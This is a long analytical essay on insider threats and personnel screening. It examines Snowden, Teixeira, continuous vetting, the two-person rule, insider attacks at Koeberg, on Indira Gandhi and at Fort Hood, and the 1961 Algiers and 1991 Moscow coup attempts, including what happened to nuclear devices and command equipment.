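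## Edward Snowden and the checks introduced after him

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator who worked for private contractors at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications. His job involved moving large numbers of files, so copying them did not look strange. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge archive of classified documents and fled to Hong Kong, then Moscow. Over the previous eight years he had passed a background investigation, a reinvestigation and two polygraphs.

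The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's co-workers. They did not interview Snowden or the co-workers directly, to avoid interfering with a future prosecution.

### The vetting he passed

A research centre at the University of Maryland sponsored Snowden for a Top Secret clearance in February 2005. The only adverse item investigators found was that a woman who knew him did not recommend giving him access to classified information. A counsellor then recommended him without reservation, and he passed a polygraph. The CIA hired him in August 2006 to look after its communications systems.

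His supervisors there counselled him six times about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. He argued by email with very senior officers after failing to get a post, and he later travelled home from an overseas posting against orders. His supervisors recommended that he not go back.

The NSA knew none of this when a contractor sponsored Snowden in March 2009. NSA security staff looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing adverse and approved him. About three weeks later, the database held an entry about him, which the committee's public report redacts, but no alert reached the NSA. In September 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of the entry, but he was back at work for the NSA by early 2012.

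Snowden had also undergone a periodic reinvestigation, which the contractor USIS completed in May 2011 without finding anything adverse. Frank Montoya, the national counterintelligence executive, reviewed that work after the leaks and found that it did not give a comprehensive picture of Snowden, according to Government Executive's *Snowden’s Background Check Deemed Inadequate* (2013). The investigators had not verified Snowden's CIA employment or spoken to his CIA supervisors. They took his word for what had happened in a past security violation he had reported. The only character references they obtained were the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

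Snowden may not have been the only person USIS checked badly. Federal News Network reported that the inspector general of the government's personnel office had been investigating the company since late 2011, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit accusing it of making false claims to the government.

### Conscience or grievance

Snowden has said that he acted to inform the public about mass surveillance he thought was wrong. By his account, he had ethical doubts while at the CIA, raised concerns with more than ten NSA officials, and reached his "breaking point" in March 2013. That month, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified to Congress about surveillance, and Snowden considered the testimony dishonest.

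The House Intelligence Committee describes Snowden as a resentful employee who lied often. In June 2012 he installed a software update that crashed several servers. When a manager sent a sarcastic email about it, Snowden accused him of "finger-pointing" and copied in an executive several levels higher. He received a sharp reprimand, and about three weeks later, on 12 July, he began downloading documents in bulk. The committee found no evidence that he had ever complained to an official about the legality or morality of surveillance, and it accuses him of lying about his army discharge, his education and his seniority.

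Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, disputed these findings in a 2016 commentary for The Century Foundation. He wrote that Snowden's army papers recorded stress fractures in both legs, not the shin splints the committee described, and that Maryland had issued him a high school equivalency diploma in 2004. Gellman was not neutral, but he cited specific records. In a footnote to its full report, the committee acknowledged the claim about the diploma but said it conflicted with two of Snowden's own statements. Snowden wrote online in 2006 that he had no diploma, and his 2012 résumé indicated that he left or graduated from "Maryland High School" in 2001. Gellman did accept that Snowden had invented a medical excuse to cover his departure for Hong Kong.

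The dates are the committee's best evidence. Snowden started downloading eight months before Clapper testified and contacted his first journalist in December 2012, so the testimony cannot have made him start. He also took many documents unrelated to surveillance, and looked through the files of people involved in hiring for a job he wanted. But the dates don't show that a row over a software update caused the leak. Snowden apologised within days, and the manager accepted. A co-worker from an earlier posting remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, which suggests that his objections were older than the quarrel. He was most likely both sincere and resentful, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

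The difference matters because screening is supposed to detect grievance. If the committee is right, Snowden fits the critical-path model well, with a history of conflict, a setback at work and a clumsy response from management, and better supervision might have stopped him. If his own account is right, his rows with managers had little to do with the leak, and a more agreeable administrator with the same beliefs could have done the same thing without giving anyone a reason to investigate him.

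Officials tend to favour the first explanation of leaking. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal, Wilder (2017) attributes spying and leaking to a flawed personality, a personal crisis and an opportunity. The article covers only "self-serving" spies, not "heroic" ones, so it offers little help with people who act on principle. Wilder accepts that colleagues cannot see some crises, including those that arise from deep-seated beliefs.

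Colleagues would have struggled to judge Snowden's beliefs. One in Hawaii heard him defend Chelsea Manning but thought he had no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work.

### Whether better checks would have stopped him

The entry in the shared database was probably the best chance to keep Snowden out. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had seen the entry in 2009. But the CIA did see it and turned him away, so the NSA might well have done the same.

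In a thorough reinvestigation in 2011, Snowden's former supervisors could also have told the NSA about his counselling sessions and disobedience. He might have lost his clearance or at least faced a hard interview, but this is uncertain because the CIA had left his clearance in good standing when he moved to the NSA. If the NSA had refused him, it would have been because of his temperament, which was unconnected with his eventual betrayal. A rule against false statements on applications would likewise have excluded Ana Montes for a reason unconnected with her spying. Refusing people for Snowden's temperament would also have excluded other quarrelsome technicians who would never have leaked anything.

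Interviewing more character references would probably have added little. An investigator might have found the co-worker who had heard Snowden's opinion of surveillance, but adjudicators do not treat opposition to a government policy as disloyalty.

Snowden also took a counterintelligence polygraph in early 2012. The first attempt was inconclusive, and he passed the second. Even a perfect test might not have helped, because his known bulk downloading began months later.

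Stronger evidence appeared in 2012, after Snowden had started, when a fellow administrator noticed that he was storing far more data than most employees and asked him why. His explanation fitted his duties, and nobody seems to have pursued the matter. An independent reviewer who compared the stored files with his assigned work could have exposed him about a year before the first newspaper story, whatever his motive.

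If Snowden acted mainly from conscience, a trusted way to object might also have changed the outcome. The committee argues that he could have gone to Congress or an inspector general with legal protection, but it concedes that the main whistleblower law for intelligence contractors did not explicitly forbid reprisals. A contractor therefore had some reason to fear for his job if he complained, although nothing shows that Snowden tried either route.

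### Insider threat programmes and the two-person rule

Some of the reforms associated with Snowden began before his leaks. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, in response to Manning's disclosures. It requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run an insider threat programme. Under standards issued in November 2012, each agency must put a senior official in charge, monitor what people do on classified networks, and let analysts combine those records with personnel, security and counterintelligence files.

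In principle, such a programme could have connected Snowden's unusual storage with his reprimand and his record at the CIA. But the order was only nine months old when he began downloading, and agencies were still working out how to implement it. After the leaks, Congress told the director of national intelligence to make sure the main intelligence agencies fully applied the standards to their most sensitive networks by October 2014.

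Monitoring compares what people do with what their jobs require. This is difficult with administrators, who have unusually wide access and often move data in bulk as part of their work. The NSA's systems raised no alarm about the volume of data Snowden copied across the network, because his duties included large transfers. He also used his privileges to search colleagues' private storage, and persuaded several of them to give him their login credentials. One of those colleagues lost their clearance and resigned.

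The two-person rule deals with this problem more directly. For example, it requires a second authorised person to take part when an administrator moves classified data onto portable storage. The House Intelligence Committee concluded that this control and a few other fairly simple ones would have greatly reduced what Snowden could take or stopped him. Congress directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most privileged administrators and to some in the tier below. The rule has an advantage over screening because nobody has to guess what the administrator believes.

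The rule depends on the second person, however, and colleagues who trusted Snowden enough to share their credentials might also have approved a transfer without looking closely. The rule also takes staff time, and the NSA was slow to introduce it. In July 2014, more than a year after the first leaks, the agency had not finished putting two-stage controls on its administrators. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users or effectively reduced the number of such users.

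### How continuous vetting works

Snowden's reinvestigation came more than six years after his first clearance. Continuous vetting, the automated checking of records on cleared staff, is meant to close such gaps. When a new record shows a possible problem, the system alerts security staff, who check whether it concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. Investigators follow up if necessary, and an adjudicator can then decide whether the person should keep the clearance. Cleared staff also update their security questionnaire every five years.

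The automated checks cover seven kinds of record, few of which have much to do with belief. The table combines two of these, credit and suspicious financial activity.

| Records | What they can show | Whether they could register conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Arrests and charges | Only if someone breaks the law for a cause |
| Terrorism | Known or suspected links | Yes, if another agency has already found the link |
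| Foreign travel | Trips abroad | Sometimes, if the destination is telling and the person travels openly |
| Credit and suspicious financial activity | Debt and unusual payments | Very rarely |
| Public records | Bankruptcies and court cases | Rarely |
| Clearance eligibility | Decisions and concerns of other agencies | Only if another agency has noticed and recorded it |

These checks work much better against people who sell secrets than against people who give them away. Montes travelled secretly and took almost no money. Snowden's objections to surveillance did not appear in criminal or credit records, so the most useful check in his case would have been the last one, a prompt alert about the CIA's concerns. The committee reports that officials have since fixed the alerting fault in the shared database.

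Coverage is now wide. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, cites the council that runs the reform as saying that all national security personnel are enrolled. The latest figures, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), show that 78 per cent of the whole vetted workforce was enrolled by April to June 2026, and 54 per cent of people in "public trust" posts that do not affect national security.

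The results are harder to judge. The council says that alerts still give officials useful information they did not already have. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a jobs site for cleared workers, puts the rate at about 1.13 such alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. A Defense Department official's figures, reported by ExecutiveGov, imply that about 3.8 million people are enrolled. At that rate, there would be roughly 43,000 new alerts a quarter. The council does not publish how many led to a spy or a leaker. Most presumably concern arrests and debts, which employers may reasonably want to know about but which are weak evidence of betrayal.

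The number of cases waiting for investigators to resolve an alert tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter to June 2026, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

As part of the reform, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most government background investigations, also stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. These were slow and sometimes poor, as Snowden's was, but in a good one an investigator talked to former supervisors and friends, who may know things that no database contains. Under continuous vetting, those conversations may never happen unless an alert or some other event prompts them. The new system could therefore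 be weaker than a good reinvestigation at detecting a person with clean records and a private conviction, though it is better than a poor one.

### Jack Teixeira's leaks

Jack Teixeira's case is a fairly easy test of these reforms. Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer support specialist in an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with an online group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and received a 15-year sentence.

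He had shown warning signs before he enlisted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), his school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at the school and racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game. Local police refused him a firearms permit because of the remarks. He enlisted in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance from 2021. In a later permit application, he cited his position of trust in the government as a reason to approve him.

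He apparently wanted to impress an audience, and conviction does not seem to have been his main motive. He invited members of the group to request information and told them he was sharing "something that very few people in fact, get to see".

From about February 2022, Jack Teixeira opened hundreds of classified documents that had nothing to do with his job. The computer system recorded this, and an audit after the leaks found it. According to Air Force memos that prosecutors filed in May 2023, someone saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. His superiors told him to stop, and in October they ordered him to give up his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his work, but he kept his access.

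Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that the Air Force's inspector general found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit had failed to act properly on what they knew, although there was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking. The Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

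By then Executive Order 13587 was more than a decade old, and the Defense Department had announced in 2021 that all its cleared staff were in continuous vetting, but neither measure stopped him. Continuous vetting does not cover private online chats, and his unit recorded his misconduct at work in memos that it did not share. A two-person rule for data transfers would not have helped much either, because it does not control what one person reads on a screen. Monitoring had the best chance of catching him, but the logs were useful only if someone reviewed them and asked why a support technician needed to read so much intelligence.

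His supervisors could have acted without deciding whether he was disloyal. They knew of a specific, repeated breach of instructions, which is much rarer among harmless staff than debt or a bad temper, and they could have cut off his access to material he did not need while they investigated. If he had been merely curious, he would have lost very little. The same response could work against someone who acts from conviction, if that person also seeks information the job does not require. Snowden did so years before his leaks, when a co-worker saw him trying to get information about the Iraq war that he did not need for his work.

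## Attacks by trusted staff at Koeberg, New Delhi and Fort Hood

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira misused their access for months, which gave other people time to notice. An insider with a gun can do all the harm within minutes, so the organisation has to recognise the danger beforehand. Conviction played a part in three insider attacks between 1982 and 2009. Rodney Wilkinson bombed a South African nuclear power station, two bodyguards shot the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, and Major Nidal Hasan opened fire on fellow soldiers at an American army base. Conviction was much easier to see in some of these attackers than in others.

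### Koeberg, 1982

Wilkinson was a white South African draughtsman and former national fencing champion. He worked with the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. On 18 and 19 December 1982, four bombs he had planted exploded at Koeberg, a nuclear power station near Cape Town that had not yet begun operating. The explosions hurt nobody but caused about 500 million rand of damage and delayed the plant by 18 months, according to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015). The Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999), which examined crimes of the apartheid era, granted him amnesty and found that his motive was clearly political.

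Wilkinson first worked at Koeberg for 18 months from 1978. In the earliest public account, *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)*, Beresford (1995) writes that Wilkinson took the job reluctantly because the commune where he lived had run out of money. Wilkinson gave a similar reason when Carrim interviewed him in *MK Special Operations Unit Project*. But Davis (2020), in *The man who blew up Koeberg*, reports that he took the job to find a way to sabotage the plant. If Davis is right, Wilkinson was already a threat when he applied. The story about money is probably more reliable, because it is older and Wilkinson later repeated it.

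Wilkinson left with a copy of the building plans and took them to the ANC in Zimbabwe. The ANC feared he was a government spy. According to Beresford, it vetted him and had scientists authenticate the plans before inviting him to carry out the attack himself.

The plant seems to have been much less careful. In mid-1982 Wilkinson returned to Cape Town after about 17 months in Zimbabwe and went to an employment agent he had used before. He pretended not to want to work at Koeberg again, but a week later the agent had no other work to offer. A contractor hired him to map pipes and valves, which gave him access to the most sensitive parts of the site. Wilkinson says nobody vetted him for either job. Van Wyk also writes that Wilkinson was hired without a background check. Eskom, the utility that runs Koeberg, did not respond to questions for the Center for Public Integrity's *South African who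 attacked a nuclear plant is a hero*.

Van Wyk argues that a check would have revealed Wilkinson's opposition to nuclear power and his army record. As a conscript in 1976, he had stolen an army truck with other soldiers and crashed it. But the army discharged him without prosecuting him, and the police did not know him as an activist, so a search of criminal records would probably have found nothing. An investigator would have had to read his army file, talk to people who knew him or ask what he had been doing in Zimbabwe.

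Wilkinson hid his plan and his link to the ANC but not his opinions, so former colleagues could have told screeners about his views. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he had sometimes denounced apartheid and the nuclear programme over drinks at the site's bar. He had talked so freely in his first job that he expected investigators to suspect him immediately. Guards also once caught him with vodka in an area his badge did not cover, but the man in charge of the guardhouse knew him from the squash club, and Wilkinson kept his access.

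Wilkinson believes he escaped scrutiny because he was white. Even in 1997, after newspapers had named him, a senior police investigator blamed the French builders and insisted that the ANC lacked the knowledge to choose the targets. Yet Paul Semark, an executive at the plant, later said that managers had expected an ANC attack and had identified 16 December as the likely date, according to the Mail & Guardian. If that is true, managers failed to check which of their own staff might be helping the ANC, even though they expected it to attack.

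The energy minister said that watertight security was very difficult with about 5,000 people working on the site. But only about 450 of them worked in the controlled area around the first reactor. The operator could have investigated that group more thoroughly, and it would have included Wilkinson.

The attackers themselves did most to limit the harm. To avoid deaths and a release of radiation, the ANC chose to attack on a weekend, before the operator had loaded the fuel. Reliability screening protects an employer's aims whether or not they are just. Stricter vetting at Koeberg would have protected a government that denied most of its people the vote, and many South Africans regard Wilkinson as a hero.

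### New Delhi, 1984

In June 1984 the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists who had occupied the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine. Gandhi and her family received death threats, and officials assigned extra guards to her home. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, quote the officer in charge of her security, who had not foreseen an attack from inside the house and said the new arrangements were meant to stop one from outside.

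Other officials suggested that Sikh guards should serve only on the outer perimeter of Gandhi's compound. She refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. On 31 October two Sikh guards shot her dead: Beant Singh, her long-serving favourite, and Satwant Singh, who had joined more recently.

A background check on Beant Singh when he was hired could not have detected anger about an assault that had not yet happened. His long service then made him seem safer. Bunn and Sagan call this the halo effect, in which managers assume that someone they like is also trustworthy. They think it is especially dangerous in organisations that regard their staff as a carefully chosen elite, because leaders who constantly praise loyalty come to believe that betrayal happens only elsewhere.

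There were strong reasons to follow the officials' advice. The assault had given members of one group a new reason to hate the prime minister, and a posting on the perimeter would have kept both killers away from her while letting the guards keep their jobs. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals solely for personal or political reasons.

But Gandhi had reasons beyond political convenience. If 20 Sikhs had been guarding her, the rule would have treated 18 loyal men as suspects because of their religion. It would also have shown Sikhs across India that the state distrusted them, which might have deepened the anger that made the guards dangerous. Religion is also a poor test of loyalty. Pakistani military personnel helped al-Qaeda in at least two attempts to kill President Pervez Musharraf, and in 2011 the Afghan president's brother was killed by his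 chief guard, who had worked with the family for seven years. At Koeberg, judging people by group seems to have protected the attacker.

Officials could have reduced the risk without singling out Sikhs by rotating all the guards at short notice and not letting any of them choose a partner. Sagan says in *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel discussion from the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, that the two killers were cousins who conspired to serve on the same detail. His earlier paper with Bunn describes the conspiracy but does not mention that the killers were related. Random rotation would have made the plot harder, but it would not have stopped a guard willing to act alone.

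### Why a second person may not help

The two-person rule works best when the two people's loyalties are independent. If one guard in 100 would join an attack, and guards are paired at random and their loyalties are unrelated, the chance that both members of a pair would join is 1 in 10,000. But an event that angers one guard may anger others, and a guard who has decided to attack can look for a partner. If a willing guard has a one-in-five chance of serving beside another, the chance that both would join rises to 1 in 500, which is 20 times higher.

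Armed bodyguards are also a weaker safeguard than a true two-person rule, because a bodyguard can shoot without anyone's agreement and his colleague may not react in time. Adding guards can therefore increase the danger. On the same made-up figures, if each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being a willing attacker, the chance that at least one of ten guards with unrelated loyalties is willing is nearly 10 per cent. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

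Evidence on how often insiders conspire is mixed. Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In a study of major thefts from heavily guarded sites, which Bunn described to the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation panel, cases with several insiders were more common than cases with one. The difference may arise because one insider often cannot rob a well-guarded site alone. Most of these criminals presumably wanted money, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people conspire out of conviction. Still, security planners seem to underrate the danger. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold bomb-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

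A two-person rule can also fail when neither person is disloyal. In 2004 robbers in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two managers at the Northern Bank, whose vault took two managers to open. The robbers escaped with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

The two-person rule still has some value, because a conspirator must find a partner and risks approaching someone who will report him. An organisation can make finding a partner harder by choosing the second person at random or from another team. It can also require more than two people for the most dangerous steps, although Bunn acknowledges that protection against groups is often expensive.

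### Fort Hood, 2009

Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist born and raised in Virginia, killed 13 people and wounded dozens more at Fort Hood in Texas on 5 November 2009. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studied the case, told the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation panel that he had radicalized openly over six years. He justified suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors, and said his duty to Islamic law came before his duty to the Constitution. One of his presentations caused such an outcry among his classmates that the instructor stopped it after a few minutes.

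Several people reported him to his superiors, and two called him a ticking time bomb, a phrase a Senate committee used as the title of its report on the attack. He also did his job badly, ranking in the bottom quarter of his cohort and often missing work or failing to answer the telephone when on call. Yet his superiors gave him good evaluations and promoted him. According to Bunn and Sagan, the Senate investigation found that the evaluations "flatly misstated" his performance and did not mention the warning signs.

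Zegart explains much of this by the incentives Hasan's superiors faced. The army was fighting two wars with only 83 per cent of the medical officers it needed, and it was especially short of mental health staff. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, whereas a transfer got rid of the problem quickly. Hasan's superiors at the Walter Reed army hospital sent him to Fort Hood, and the officer who arranged the move told a colleague there, "You're getting our worst."

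The army's records made it easy to transfer Hasan to a new commander. The evaluation form was mostly yes-or-no questions, and had no room for concerns unless the writer wanted to block a promotion. Commanders recorded warning signs in more detailed local files, but they threw these away when an officer moved, so Hasan's new commander could not see what earlier ones had written.

The FBI had a separate chance to stop Hasan. Almost a year before the attack, it intercepted an email in which he asked Anwar al-Awlaki, a senior al-Qaeda cleric in Yemen, whether a Muslim American soldier who killed fellow soldiers would be a martyr. An FBI-led task force in San Diego wanted an investigation, but the Washington task force was responsible for Hasan and gave the case a lower priority. It assigned a Defense Department investigator with no counterterrorism experience, who spent four hours searching databases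 and interviewed nobody.

The investigator saw Hasan's favourable evaluations and decided the emails were for research. He also thought that someone with criminal plans would have hidden his name. Zegart argues that he was looking for a crime that Hasan had committed or was committing, when he should have asked whether Hasan might become dangerous. Each task force then assumed that the other was watching for further messages. Hasan and al-Awlaki exchanged 16 more messages before the shooting, but neither task force saw them. A supervisor in Washington later said he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them.

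Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory. Early reviews of the attack gave this fear considerable weight, but Zegart considers the army's and the FBI's ordinary procedures more important. The best evidence for her view is that Hasan's superiors also tolerated his absences, which they could have punished without mentioning religion or politics. She also argues that when nine people make the same bad decision, as the nine superiors disciplined by the Pentagon did, the cause is probably systemic. That argument is weaker, because all nine could have feared seeming to discriminate.

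Hasan's superiors could have acted on what he had said and done, and applied the same standard to an officer of any faith who defended the killing of civilians. They did not have to judge him by his religion, as Gandhi was advised to judge her guards.

### What better screening could change

Screening would have had a fair chance of stopping Wilkinson, mainly because his employers apparently did none. Interviews with former colleagues and questions about Zimbabwe might have been enough to keep him out of the most sensitive areas. But a more discreet man with a clean army record would probably have passed. Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks solve the insider problem, because the checks often miss warning signs and people change after they are hired. They cite Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from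 a Russian facility in 1992.

Ordinary reinvestigations would probably not have exposed Gandhi's guards. Less than five months passed between the assault on the temple and her death, so a check every five years would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of falling in that period. Continuous vetting would have helped only if the guards' anger had produced an arrest or some other record. An organisation could instead interview its staff privately after any event likely to turn some of them against it, and give them an easy way to ask for another post. That might help someone who is wavering, but a guard who has already decided to kill would lie. Limits on what each guard can do are more likely to stop him.

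Changes to personnel procedures would have been more likely to prevent the Fort Hood attack than the other two. The army needed a file of serious concerns that followed Hasan to each post, and someone other than his immediate superior who could quickly restrict his duties while investigators looked into those concerns. It could have discovered his views without a new test. Few harmless staff openly support attacks on civilians or colleagues, so acting on such support would produce few false positives.

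Such a system still depends on people reporting what they hear. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required his colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of the union members did. He was arrested in Yemen in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan do not report that he harmed any of the plants.

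People who do report a colleague may regret it. Bunn spoke to a worker at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, who had reported a specialist for acting strangely. Managers kept the specialist away from enriched uranium for a couple of weeks while they looked into it. The worker's boss then complained that losing the specialist's skills would put the work weeks behind, and Bunn expects the worker will never report anyone again.

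## Senior officials who tried to seize power in Algiers in 1961 and Moscow in 1991

A worker who distrusts a colleague can report him to a superior, but this helps little when the superiors are the threat. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, just as France was preparing a nuclear test in the Algerian desert. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the chairman of the KGB, the Soviet security service, joined a plot that held President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and cut off his nuclear command equipment. Both attempts collapsed within days. They are the closest precedents for capable people at the top of an institution using their standing to try to take power, and nothing suggests that screening helped stop either one.

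### The generals in Algiers

Maurice Challe, Raoul Salan, Edmond Jouhaud and André Zeller led the 1961 revolt in Algiers. Salan had commanded French forces in Indochina and then in Algeria. Jouhaud had led resistance to the German occupation around Bordeaux and later became inspector general of the air force. Challe had also joined the wartime resistance, and de Gaulle gave him command of the forces in Algeria in December 1958.

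The fullest study of the revolt's nuclear side is by Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*. He traces the generals' anger to May 1958, when an army revolt in Algiers, partly manipulated by de Gaulle's supporters, brought down the French government and returned de Gaulle to power. The army expected him to keep Algeria, where about 480,000 French troops, mostly conscripts, were fighting an independence movement. Instead he raised the possibility of self-determination in September 1959, and 75 per cent of voters approved it in a January 1961 referendum. On 11 April he spoke of a possible "sovereign Algerian State". His opponents in the army became convinced by such statements that they were about to lose Algeria, and Challe took charge of a conspiracy.

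The rebels took Algiers on the night of 21 April. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) quotes their radio announcement that the army had seized control of Algeria and the Sahara. At least six regiments supported them from the start, and by morning about 25,000 troops backed them, roughly one in twenty of the French forces in Algeria. They had also planned to act against Paris, but the authorities there stopped that part of the plot within hours.

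The four generals in Algiers had all retired, so they had no formal authority over anyone. They depended on serving officers who were used to obeying them or shared their views. Checks on current staff would not have covered the generals, even though they still had influence in the army.

### The nuclear device at Reggane

Staff at France's test site near Reggane, deep in the Sahara, were preparing a plutonium device for the country's fourth nuclear test. They had most recently scheduled the test for 1 May because the device needed more work. On 22 April, within hours of hearing about the coup, de Gaulle brought the test forward. The formal order was to detonate the device on or after 24 April.

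Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test group and knew him well from the air force. According to Yves Rocard, one of the scientists behind the French bomb, Challe asked Thiry not to set off his "little bomb" but to keep it for the rebels, because it would always be useful. Thiry hesitated. Some witnesses say he sided with the rebels for a day, while others say he was only being vague until he saw who was winning. On 23 April the base learned that General Gustave Mentré, who commanded French forces in the Sahara, had joined the revolt. Mentré's headquarters ordered every unit in the region, including the test site, to obey Challe.

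Thiry had some freedom to act because his test group answered to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris and depended on Algiers only for supplies. But he couldn't be sure of the soldiers around him. The army had brought in 424 men for an exercise in nuclear conditions, and some troops at the base sympathised with the rebels more or less openly. The colonel in charge of the site kept the armoured units out in the desert sun on the pretext of an exercise. To move the device's core to the firing tower, about 50 kilometres away, the technical director sent out an empty, heavily guarded convoy while an engineer drove the core there in a small Citroën.

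The base cut communications with Algiers at 3 a.m. on 25 April and detonated the device just after 6 a.m. The explosion yielded about one kiloton or less, instead of the expected 6 to 18, probably because of sandstorms, the rush or both. The staff at Reggane did not know that the generals had given up about four hours earlier.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Donald Brennan (1968) and Leonard Spector (1987) gave the standard account, that France exploded the device to keep it out of rebel hands. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, wrote in 2008 that former French officials had convinced him this never happened. He seems to have softened that view later, since RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) says the generals "conceivably" might have ended up with a nuclear device.

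Tertrais takes a position between these two. Three people who had been close to de Gaulle said he moved the test to show the rebels and the world that he was still in charge. If he had mainly feared that the rebels would capture the device, he could have ordered the staff to destroy it at once. But Thiry chose 25 April partly out of fear for the device's security, as well as because of heat and wind. Tertrais finds no evidence that the generals planned to seize it. They would have had to send perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 men about 1,000 miles south when they needed those men to hold the coastal cities. They also could not easily have used it as a weapon, because an automated mechanism in the firing tower was supposed to assemble it. They might still have used it for blackmail or publicity, as some of the staff feared.

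Tertrais's account is the most convincing of these, although it relies heavily on what participants remembered decades later. The historian Roxanne Panchasi, in *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (Jadaliyya, 2022), accepts his view that the danger of capture should not be exaggerated. She pays more attention to the harm the government itself did by deliberately exposing nearly 200 soldiers to the test to study how they would perform in a nuclear war.

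The low risk of capture depended on the coup failing quickly. Tertrais argues that the rebels' best way to get the device was to win, because they would then have commanded the troops at Reggane. They would not have had to fight for the device, so fences and guards would not have protected it.

### The plotters in Moscow

The Soviet plotters still held their posts. Vladimir Kryuchkov had worked for the KGB since 1967, had run its foreign intelligence arm for 14 years and had been its chairman since 1988. Marshal Dmitri Yazov had joined the army in 1941 and become defence minister in 1987. Both had reached these posts under Gorbachev. Vice President Gennady Yanaev was the plot's public face.

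The Moscow plotters acted just before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that would have given much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. They feared the treaty would break up the country they had served all their lives. Some of them also had their jobs to protect. On 29 July Gorbachev had met privately with Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the leader of Kazakhstan. By most accounts the three men discussed replacing Kryuchkov and Yazov, and the KGB recorded the conversation.

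On 18 August a delegation arrived at Gorbachev's holiday residence at Foros, in Crimea. It included his own chief of staff, Valery Boldin, and the KGB general in charge of his bodyguards. According to Russian Life (2016), they told Gorbachev to declare a state of emergency or let Yanaev take over, and he refused. The next morning the plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that an Emergency Committee was running the country.

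Kryuchkov's part in the plot matters most for screening because he chaired the KGB, which watched Soviet officials and army officers for signs of disloyalty and should have detected a conspiracy like his. An officer who suspected him would have had to report him to Kryuchkov's subordinates or find a way to reach Gorbachev, whose guards and telephones the KGB also controlled. The American nuclear programme had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since commanders certify the staff who see them most.

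### What happened to Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase

Officers followed Gorbachev everywhere with a briefcase containing equipment for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates testimony that Russian prosecutors later took about what happened to it. Three officers were on duty in a guest house about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house. At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August 1991, all their communications failed except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, and the exchange soon stopped answering too.

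General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded Soviet ground forces and was part of the plot, told the senior officer on duty that the equipment was meant to be off for 24 hours and that the president knew about it. The officer kept trying to restore the connection and asked the head of Gorbachev's bodyguards what was going on. The general told him it was none of his business.

In Moscow, the colonel who ran the nuclear briefcase system was told the next morning that a rockslide had cut the cable. He had already heard about the Emergency Committee on the radio and guessed that the explanation was false. His superiors told him to bring the briefcase back, but he could not telephone his men at Foros until one of Kryuchkov's deputies allowed it. That evening the officers erased the briefcase's memory and flew with it to Moscow. Russian Life reports that Boldin took the briefcase from Foros on the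 first day, but the officers' testimony contradicts this.

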